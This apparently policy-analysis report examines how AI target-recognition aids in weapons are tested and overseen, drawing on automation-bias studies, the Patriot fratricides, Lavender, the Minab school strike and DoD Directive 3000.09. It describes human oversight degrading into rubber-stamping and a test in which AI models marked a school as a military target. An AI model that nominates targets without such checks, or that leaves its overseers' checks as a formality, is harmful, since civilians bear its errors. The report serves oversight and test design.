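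Holbrook and colleagues used a task closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Volunteers saw a quick series of images, decided whether one showed an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they usually reversed their decision. About 70 percent of their first answers were correct, compared with about 50 percent of their final ones. Real software is better than random, so it would reduce accuracy less on average, but the volunteers could not tell that the advice was worthless.

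In the largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or enemy, and some could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests a short introduction to AI might make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting its errors. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the study can't provide a rejection rate for trained crews.

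*Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (2017), by Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, reports an experiment in which 28 soldiers found and identified simulated people in a virtual environment, by day and by night, with and without software that highlighted figures. The software helped the soldiers detect people, especially at night, and they identified highlighted figures more accurately than others. The researchers also made the software more likely to highlight either hostile or friendly figures, and the soldiers adjusted to this, but less than was ideal. The highlighting influenced whom the soldiers considered hostile, although it did not explicitly identify anyone as hostile or friendly.

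### The F-16 trial of 1993

In 1993, the US Air Force flight-tested an experimental ATR aid fitted to the targeting pod of an F-16. The pod's infrared camera had a field of view 1.67 degrees wide, which crews compared to looking through a drinking straw. Turner and colleagues compared performance with and without the aid over 29 flights. On each flight, the pilot made two passes with the aid and two without it over groups of tanks, support vehicles and other mobile targets, making 58 passes of each kind in total. Pilots received coordinates of varying accuracy so that they had an area to search.

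On unaided passes, the pilot found the vehicles with the camera, marked them one after another and simulated as many missile launches as possible. On aided passes, the software marked targets in order of confidence and waited for the pilot to press "launch" or "disregard". The evaluators counted correct and incorrect targets and simulated launches, recorded the range, and asked pilots about their workload.

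The test could not show whether pilots would catch the software's errors, because they were told to follow its recommendations "explicitly". The Air Force classified the results. Turner says the flights produced only trend information because they had too few trials and too little experimental control.

Turner then had 12 people look for targets in infrared video from the flights so that the Air Force could compare them with three ATR devices on the same footage. The people detected fewer targets as the distance increased, and the decline was steeper in humid air. Such a comparison can show whether a person or a device is better at a given range, but not how they would perform together. Military Times repeats separate accuracy figures for human analysts and the Pentagon's Maven programme, which have the same limitation.

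### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification transponder was not working properly, and the battery lacked some of the codes and communications that might have corrected the mistake. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust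 the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew made the decision in this case, but they had little information besides the classification they were supposed to judge. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005, also found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This design suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The board noted that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the area could have encountered friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen. It recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software,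 displays and training.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call described Lavender, software that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Their account relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender used intelligence about people, unlike ATR, which uses images of objects. The officers said that it marked up to 37,000 people, and that the army approved its wide use after manually checking several hundred of its choices and finding about 10 percent wrong. They said they often spent around 20 seconds on a person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

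The Israeli military denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal requirements.

The officers' figure is a share of nominations, so if it is right, the precision was 90 percent and about 3,700 of 37,000 names could have been wrong. Checking the target's sex would remove few of these. If a fifth of the wrong names led to women and the check caught all of them, the share of wrong targets would fall only from 10 to about 8 percent. The 10 percent also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. One source told +972 that the training data had included civil defence workers. If the checkers used a similarly loose definition, they would have counted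 some mistakes as correct.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182. The New York Times reported in March that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) notes that the reported findings also blamed outdated targeting data.

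The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and an American intelligence database still listed it as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises a Bloomberg report based on officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site by 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. Planners had to assess more than 1,000 targets within days. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team looked at the site.

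If five reviewers each had an independent 80 percent chance of catching an error, all five would miss it about one time in 3,000. If all five relied on the same database entry, they might do little better than one reviewer. The reviewers may have had another chance to catch the mistake. According to sources cited in Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence for "expediency".

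Sources disagree about AI's role in the strike at Minab. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials have said that the Maven Smart System helped identify top-priority targets in the campaign, but their statements do not show what it did at Minab. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people instead. Semafor adds that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the target at Minab was a fixed site already on file.

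EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the further claim that Maven recommended the site. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry by 23 October, so claims about its findings on AI come from unnamed officials. They mainly describe an old database error that several human reviews missed. It is still unclear whether Maven proposed the school, ranked it or only displayed a target that people had already listed.

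In a later experiment, the evaluation company Vals gave several AI models public satellite images of the site and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials, more than any other model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The images showed a wall between the school and the compound. The result reveals a serious weakness, but the test covered only one school and included no human reviewer. Vals also did not establish that anyone had used these models in the strike.

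### From approving to monitoring

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine for choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV carried its report. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current systems, and it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

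The difference between approving and monitoring matters when operators run out of time. Suppose the operator who rejects 80 percent of false nominations can examine only half of the nominations in the town, chosen at random. If each strike needs approval, the unexamined half don't go ahead. The operator approves about 2.3 true and 2 false nominations, so the army misses more targets but the share of wrong strikes stays at 46 percent. If the system attacks unless the operator stops it, all the unexamined nominations go ahead. About 12 strikes are then wrong instead of 2, or 72 percent of the total. A test of approval is therefore a poor guide to how safe the same operator and software would be under monitoring.

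### Real safeguard or formality

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, argues for keeping people in charge of lethal decisions. He writes that people can infer intent from behaviour and context, while software only compares patterns. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos describes approving an attack because radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but that a person should still have made the decision.

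His experience also shows how little human judgement can do when every source agrees. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). On this view, an operator with too little time and no independent information is there mainly to take responsibility for the software's choice.

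Both sides could be right about different systems. An operator with five minutes and a second camera may catch most errors, while one with 20 seconds and only the software's own image may catch almost none. Testers can find out by comparing how often operators approve true and false nominations under actual operating conditions. Confirmation is a real safeguard if operators approve 98 percent of the true nominations and 20 percent of the false ones, but a formality if they approve 95 percent of the false ones as well. An army's approval records alone cannot be used to tell these cases apart, because operators may approve 99 percent of nominations either because the software is excellent or because they have stopped checking.

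### Testing with planted errors

Testers can measure the difference by planting false nominations of objects whose true identity they know. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. For a targeting system, the planted errors should be mistakes the software has actually made on civilian vehicles whose identities were established on the ground. If testers plant only obvious errors, such as buses and cows, operators will reject nearly all of them and the result will greatly overstate how well operators catch the software's mistakes.

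The proportion of false nominations has to be realistic too. Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that volunteers searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7 percent of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Operators may likewise stop expecting errors if the software is usually right. A test in which half the nominations are false would keep them unusually alert.

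Testing operators with a realistic proportion of false nominations takes many hours. If 2 percent of nominations are false, testers need 5,000 nominations to include 100 false ones, which is about 83 hours of work at one nomination a minute. If operators reject 80 of the 100, the 95 percent interval for their rejection rate runs from about 71 to 87 percent, and it should be wider if the decisions come from only a few people.

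Operators should work at the expected pace, with the real display, for full shifts that include nights, so that testers can compare the first hour with the last. The operators should have the same orders as in combat and must not know which nominations are planted. Testers should score the final decision to strike or not, and count the real targets that neither the software nor the operator found. They should also test some operators without the software to see whether it makes people overlook things they would otherwise notice. Another group could record an opinion before seeing the software's label, which would show how often operators change a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing it.

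Operators in an exercise know that nobody will die, which may make them more careless than in combat, or more careful because they know someone is scoring them. Testers could avoid that problem by planting false nominations during real operations, but an operator who approved one could cause a real attack on civilians. Testers would need a reliable way to stop the approval from reaching the weapon, and they would have to test that safeguard first.

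## What DoD Directive 3000.09 requires of tests

The main American rules on testing these weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It requires realistic tests of every weapon it covers, but does not set a maximum error rate, a confidence level or a minimum number of trials.

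### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, identify and prioritise possible targets, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack.

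A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, so a munition that an operator sends against four tanks in a column is semi-autonomous. A munition sent to attack any T-72 it finds in a valley is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific target group.

For homing munitions that lock on after launch, the category depends partly on how crews use them. Such a munition counts as semi-autonomous if tactics "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the seeker's search area are the ones the operator chose. If the seeker searches a square 100 metres across, the square would contain two civilian vehicles on average in the example town, which has 2,000 spread over 10 square kilometres. If the vehicles are scattered at random, the chance that the square contains none is e^−2, or about 14 percent. On farmland with 20 vehicles per 10 square kilometres, the chance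 is 98 percent. The directive sets no minimum probability, so the same munition could plausibly be semi-autonomous over the farmland and hard to describe that way over the town.

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It may therefore not cover software like Maven, which can suggest targets for many weapons from a headquarters. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system.

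Another definition affects which errors a test counts. The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets" of American operations, including unacceptable collateral damage. An operator might approve a strike on a civilian lorry, believing it to be military. On a narrow reading, the strike was intended because the operator meant to hit that lorry, so a test that counted only unintended engagements would leave out false nominations that operators approved. On a broader reading, the operator meant to attack a military lorry, so the strike counts as an unintended engagement. Testers who report a rate of unintended engagements need to explain which reading they used.

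### What the tests have to show

Developmental and operational tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic surroundings, against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

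The directive defines failure broadly, listing human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes. A developer therefore cannot exclude strikes on decoys from the results on the grounds that the enemy caused them. The glossary defines "minimize" loosely, as reducing the risk of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission, but it does not define an acceptable level.

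The directive requires the countermeasures in a test to be "realistic and practicable", which leaves the test's planners much discretion. They might allow an opposing team to use tarpaulins and wooden decoys but not a captured copy of the weapon, although a real enemy may well obtain one. The directive also requires tests to show that any AI is robust "according to design requirements". If those requirements do not mention civilian lorries, the software could meet them without anyone measuring how often it mistakes such lorries for targets.

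Two programmes could claim sufficient confidence based on very different amounts of evidence. One might test its software on 60 civilian vehicles and another on 24,000, both without an error. By the rule of three, the first result would be consistent with an average of up to 100 false nominations in the example town, and the second with up to 0.25.

There is a reasonable case against setting a single false-positive limit for all weapons. An anti-ship missile over open ocean would encounter few civilian objects, while a drone over a town would encounter thousands, so the same limit could be needlessly strict for the missile and far too loose for the drone. The directive instead calls for a standard that matches the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. But it does not require each programme to state its own limit, as it could have, with a confidence level and the conditions in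 which the limit applies.

### Who sets the standards

The directive divides the work between several offices.

| Office | Main testing duties |
|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Oversees standards and metrics for developmental testing |
| DOT&E | Oversees standards for operational testing, and judges whether the systems under its oversight have met them |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer | Issues guidance on testing AI |
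| Military services, Special Operations Command and defence agencies | Design the weapons and carry out the tests |

The under secretary also oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. This is the closest the directive comes to making someone responsible for limiting errors. The clause is about research priorities, and it sets no deadline and does not require the thresholds to be published. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any. Individual programmes may have numerical limits in their requirements, but outsiders can seldom see those documents.

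DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024, gives more detailed procedures for operational tests. Two guidebooks that followed in 2025 give nonbinding advice on developmental testing.

These documents belong to a body of test policy that the Pentagon is rewriting. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared that policy with the practice of leading companies and made 13 recommendations, such as involving testers earlier, testing in repeated short rounds, using virtual copies of weapons and collecting users' opinions throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. As of March 2026, it planned to revise its department-wide test policies by the end of the year, while the Army and Navy expected to finish revising theirs by the end of 2027. The recommendations are mainly about fielding weapons sooner. A virtual copy could also speed up tests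 of target recognition, but only if testers have compared its errors with those of the real weapon.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive on military AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It is broader than the American directive because it covers AI across defence, including decision aids that are not part of a weapon. It calls for evidence of safety and legal compliance throughout a system's life. Like the American directive, it leaves the acceptable rate of misidentification to be worked out for each system.

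### Testing after the software changes

After the initial operational test, the services must test any further changes to the weapon to ensure that they have not degraded "critical safety features". DOT&E can require extra tests of each new "operating state", which is the weapon's status, such as searching or attacking. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

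These triggers suit conventional software better than a neural network. If a developer retrains a network on new pictures of tanks, the weapon's operating states don't change, because it still searches, tracks and attacks in the same order. But it may now nominate harvesters that the earlier version ignored. Rainey's experiments showed that retraining alone can change how a network responds to the same images. The general duty to test changes would still apply, but whether testers would measure the false-positive rate again depends on whether they consider ignoring civilian vehicles a critical safety feature.

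Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data. Quick reprogramming helps an army correct mistakes it discovers in combat, but every correction creates another version to test. A stored set of labelled civilian vehicles would make many of these repeat tests cheap, provided developers had not trained the AI on it.

### Weapons that skip senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. Before development, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that there are plans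 for realistic tests. Before fielding, they check that the tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and that lawyers have completed a review.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this process:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or mass attacks, if they select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) as targets;
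- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same restriction;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

An air defence system like Patriot would probably qualify for the exemption on defending bases. Such systems can still kill people by mistake, as Patriot did in 2003, because even a crewed aircraft counts as materiel.

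Exempt weapons must still be tested. The directive's testing section applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the Pentagon acquires them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the testing requirements.

A weapon that has passed the review needs another if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive does not say how large the difference must be. For example, if an army moved a drone from farmland to a town, its precision could fall sharply even though the weapon had not changed. A cautious reviewer would call that a substantial difference, but a service that wanted to use the drone quickly might argue that the original approval already covered "populated areas".

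### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and to eliminate redundant work and anything the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects. According to Military Times' account of the audit, the office went from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30. GAO's figures show a rise to 45 by January 2026.

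The recovery was uneven. The group that oversees land weapons fell from 19 positions to 4 and recovered only to 5. The air warfare group went from 14 to 4 to 6, and the cyber group from 10 to 5 to 9. DOT&E staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to assess, some in fields they did not know well. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps in expertise. This gap matters for target recognition because an enemy is likely to use jamming as a countermeasure.

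DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The list had included between 237 and 266 programmes in each of the four previous years. Not all of the removals reduced scrutiny, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, programmes per authorised civilian position rose from about 2.1 to 3.8. This is a rough measure of workload, because the positions include administrators and leave out military staff and contractors.

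The largest gap may be in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and new equipment. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, Military Times reports. The directive requires realistic tests of any autonomous weapon among the other 95 or so, but it has DOT&E judge the results only for systems it oversees. For the rest, the service that wants the weapon also decides whether the tests were good enough. DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that services could use the middle tier to skip some tests.

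GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and it did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. But this is weak evidence that none did, because the cuts left fewer people to find such faults.

Expertise in AI is also scarce elsewhere in the Pentagon. For another report in October 2026, GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Officials from four of the ten said their project's requirements did not follow the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest. The division that helps to teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised positions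 by February 2026.

### The dispute over a new version

Hegseth defended the change in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The reasoning is that troops are in danger while they wait for a weapon, so slow testing can also lead to deaths.

Hegseth's September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also tells officials to grant interim approval when tests point to "low or manageable risk". But a commander cannot tell whether fielding a weapon early is safer than waiting unless someone has measured how often it would fire at the wrong target.

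The memo also tells officials to reuse test results from other parts of the government for commanders who face the same threat. This avoids repeating tests unnecessarily, but the same threat can appear among very different non-targets. A counter-drone weapon tested at a desert base may have encountered little besides hostile drones and birds. Near a city, it would also encounter delivery drones, police helicopters and light aircraft, and the desert results would provide little evidence of how the weapon handles them.

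At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, agreed that it "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran, The Cipher Brief reports. He gave the examples of machines that hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor that would have about 90 seconds to hit a hypersonic missile, and said that policy has to account for the different levels of risk that autonomous systems carry.

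Michael's examples support separate rules for different uses. An interceptor with 90 seconds to act leaves little time for a human to confirm the target, but there are also few civilian objects in its path. The examples do not show that a munition over a crowded road needs less testing. The 2023 directive made Michael's office responsible for minimum thresholds, so he could address part of the problem without a new directive.

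Critics object to both the directive and the cuts to DOT&E, which weaken scrutiny under it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 version "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of starting again. Senator Jack Reed called the DOT&E cuts "reckless and damaging", and the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify them, according to an August 2026 letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

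By then, President Trump had already ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December.

The Pentagon is reorganising the people who would apply the directive. In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, an existing task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems together. A Senate bill would go further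 and give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. The services already run their own operational test centres, such as AFOTEC, so the arrangement would not be new in principle. But a command whose mission is to field drones quickly would have a strong interest in passing them, and DOT&E has fewer people to check its results.

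## The test record of target-recognising weapons since the 1980s

Since the 1980s, the Pentagon has tested weapons that pick out their own targets. Public test or audit reports on five of them, all American, give enough detail to compare how often the weapons hit and why they missed.

Weapons often miss on test ranges for reasons unrelated to recognition, such as a parachute that fails to open, a fuze that does not fire, or a bad datalink message that sends the weapon to the wrong place. A hit can also be weak evidence of recognition, because a weapon that attacks any warm vehicle will score well on a range where every vehicle is a target.

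### The Sensor Fuzed Weapon

The US Air Force developed this cluster weapon to destroy several tanks in one pass. An aircraft drops a dispenser over a group of vehicles, and the dispenser releases ten submunitions with four projectiles each. Each projectile uses an infrared sensor to scan the ground for a heat source, such as an engine compartment, and fires an armour-piercing slug into it. GAO's *Munitions Procurement* (1991) describes no step in which the weapon distinguishes between types of vehicle.

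GAO found that the Air Force had overcome serious faults in early versions, including warheads that set off neighbouring ones. By May 1991, 33 developmental tests had succeeded and two had failed. Of 14 operational tests, mostly with F-16s flying low and fast, 11 succeeded. A preliminary analysis traced the three failures to the aircraft, whose bomb release unit had vibrated in unusual air currents. In 27 tests with live warheads that the Air Force had analysed, the average number of vehicles killed per pass was about 60 percent above the requirement, and five tests fell short of it.

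The target force included trucks as well as tanks, personnel carriers and artillery, so hitting a truck counted as hitting a target. GAO mentions no civilian vehicles in the tests, and kills per pass would not have revealed attacks on them. A dispenser holds 40 projectiles, and if three of them killed tanks, the score would be the same whether the other 37 hit civilian vehicles or bare ground.

The Air Force ran ten tests with countermeasures meant to confuse the sensor and altimeter, but had analysed only three, all of which exceeded the requirement. It also released the weapon mainly at low altitude, although simulations showed that the weapon was generally less effective when dropped from higher up. GAO advised against production because the Air Force had not compared the weapon's cost and effectiveness with those of all the alternatives. The Air Force bought the weapon anyway and used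 it in Iraq in 2003.

### SADARM in technical and operational tests

Sense and Destroy Armor (SADARM) was an artillery shell for attacking self-propelled howitzers and other lightly armoured vehicles. Each shell released two submunitions, which spun as they fell and searched the ground with radar and infrared sensors. A submunition fired a metal penetrator at a target if it detected one and was supposed to destroy itself if it didn't. According to GAO's *Army Acquisition* (1993), the programme was almost seven years late and had failed the Army's reliability standards.

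The results then improved. DOT&E's *Sense and Destroy Armor (SADARM)* reports that 11 of 26 submunitions hit in 1994, at a range of about 15 kilometres, and 8 of 18 hit in 1996, at 18 kilometres. In 1997 the Army fired SADARM in Arizona and Alaska, in rain, sun and snow, at vehicles protected by nets, foliage and earth banks. DOT&E concluded that a submunition that worked and arrived over the target could find and destroy it in various conditions.

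In August 1998 soldiers in Alaska fired 120 SADARM shells at targets 19.4 kilometres away. SADARM made fewer kills than required, and DOT&E judged it not effective. DOT&E gives no hit count but lists three possible reasons for the poor result: unreliable submunitions at long range, countermeasures, and wind over the target.

Recognition was probably not the main problem. The targets and their countermeasures were nearly identical to those in the Alaskan technical tests a year earlier, but the range and the method of aiming had changed. In the technical tests, the Army had calculated its aim from wind conditions at the target, which troops in combat would not know. Reliability was also poor. In separate tests at about 18 kilometres, only 11 of 25 submunitions (44 percent) worked, against a requirement of 80 percent. If the same share worked in the operational test, about 106 of the 240 submunitions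 could have found a target.

The 1997 tests also show how testers can overlook a possible misidentification. The Army had placed other military vehicles, including a tank, around the main targets. About 30 submunitions struck real vehicles, among them a T-72 tank, which is not lightly armoured. DOT&E treated these hits as useful data on the warhead's effect on different vehicles and reported none of them as recognition errors. The Army eventually bought only a small fraction of the 50,189 shells it had planned to buy.

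### The Brilliant Anti-Armor submunition

The Army began developing the Brilliant Anti-Armor submunition (BAT) in 1984 to attack moving columns of tanks far behind enemy lines. A missile would release 13 of these small gliders. Each would use acoustic sensors to find the vehicles, then an infrared seeker to steer itself into one of them.

DOT&E's *Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS) Block II* is unusually useful because it gives a cause for each failed test. By late 1997 the contractor had completed 14 flights, and six had succeeded. In three of the other eight, the submunition failed to acquire a target. The remaining five had mechanical or electrical causes:

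- a fogged infrared window and a fault in the deployment system;
- another deployment fault;
- contaminated cooling gas in the seekers of two submunitions dropped together;
- a warhead that exploded too early;
- crossed wires in a parachute release.

DOT&E put the submunition's reliability at 0.67, just below the 0.68 it needed to enter production. That figure matches six successes in nine scored flights. It apparently leaves out four flights that had not yet been scored, including all three in which the submunition failed to acquire a target. If all four counted as failures, reliability would drop to 6 out of 13, or 0.46.

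GAO's *Brilliant Antiarmor Submunition* (1997) called the production decision planned for that December premature, because the Army would not have completed a crucial technical demonstration by then. The Pentagon and the Army had also agreed in 1995 to relax the performance criteria for production.

In August 2000 a missile released 13 of the submunitions over 21 remotely controlled vehicles moving along a track at White Sands, New Mexico. Seven hit, according to Lockheed Martin's *Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS) Block II Missile Successfully Completes Developmental Test* (2000). The hit count does not show whether the other six malfunctioned or failed to find a vehicle. Since all 21 vehicles were targets, no submunition could have hit the wrong vehicle.

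By then a loaded missile cost almost $2.6 million, 77 percent more than the 1995 estimate, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2000). The Army later abandoned the missile and converted the submunition into Viper Strike, a glide bomb that homes on a laser spot, so a person chose the target instead of the acoustic sensors.

### The Non-Line-of-Sight missile in 2010

Soldiers were to fire this missile from a container at vehicles up to 40 kilometres away. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2009 report, it could follow a laser spot all the way, start with the laser and switch to its infrared seeker, search for a target by itself with the seeker, or fly to coordinates using satellite navigation. By September 2009 it had succeeded in 8 of 13 flights, or 62 percent, against a requirement of 85 percent.

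From 26 January to 5 February 2010, soldiers at White Sands fired six missiles in the first test of this kind, Inside Defense reported. The two that hit used laser designation. The other four missed a moving tank at 20 kilometres, a moving infantry vehicle at 10, a stationary tank at 30 and a stationary truck at 35. According to *NLOS Missile Not Very Precise* (2010), which relays a Defense News report, the missile aimed at the infantry vehicle landed 20 metres away and the one aimed at the truck 25 kilometres away.

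Those two misses probably had different causes. A missile that lands 25 kilometres from a truck almost certainly never had the truck in view, which suggests a fault in flight or navigation. The seeker could have caused the 20-metre miss. Defense Media Network reported soon afterwards that the Army knew the reasons for two of the four misses and was still investigating the others.

*Details Emerge On Army's Failed NLOS-LS Missile* (2010) reports that David Duma, DOT&E's principal deputy, told Congress that missiles using the infrared seeker hit 5 out of 11 times in the 2009 and 2010 tests. The 95 percent confidence interval for that hit rate is 17 to 77 percent. New navigation software caused six of the seven system aborts in the February tests. The Pentagon cancelled the missile later in 2010.

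### Small Diameter Bomb II

The Small Diameter Bomb II has the longest public test record, and its results are mostly good. In its normal mode, the bomb flies towards a target that someone else has already found. It receives the target's position before release, and a datalink can update that position until the bomb's radar and infrared seeker finds the target. In its other two modes, the bomb follows a laser spot or flies to fixed coordinates. The public reports describe only one classification task, telling wheeled vehicles from tracked ones.

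DOT&E's *SDB II* for fiscal 2016 reports that the bomb correctly classified and successfully engaged its target in 15 of 19 guided flights. Three of the other flights had failures, and in the fourth the bomb struck the secondary target. A year later, DOT&E reported 19 successes and three failures in 22 flights, and did not mention the secondary target. Three more flights cannot add four successes, so someone must have rescored or replaced an earlier result. The 2018 report repeats 19 out of 22, although the Air Force had dropped 13 more bombs in its confidence tests by then.

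Those confidence tests came closest to examining misidentification. They included satellite jamming, simple deception, targets that stopped and started, and cluttered areas with "decoy or confuser targets". DOT&E reported in 2018 that the Air Force dropped 31 bombs, with 25 successes and six failures. The bomb had difficulty hitting stationary targets until the developer changed the software and the Air Force changed its procedures. DOT&E does not say how many bombs the Air Force dropped with decoys present or whether any of them hit a decoy.

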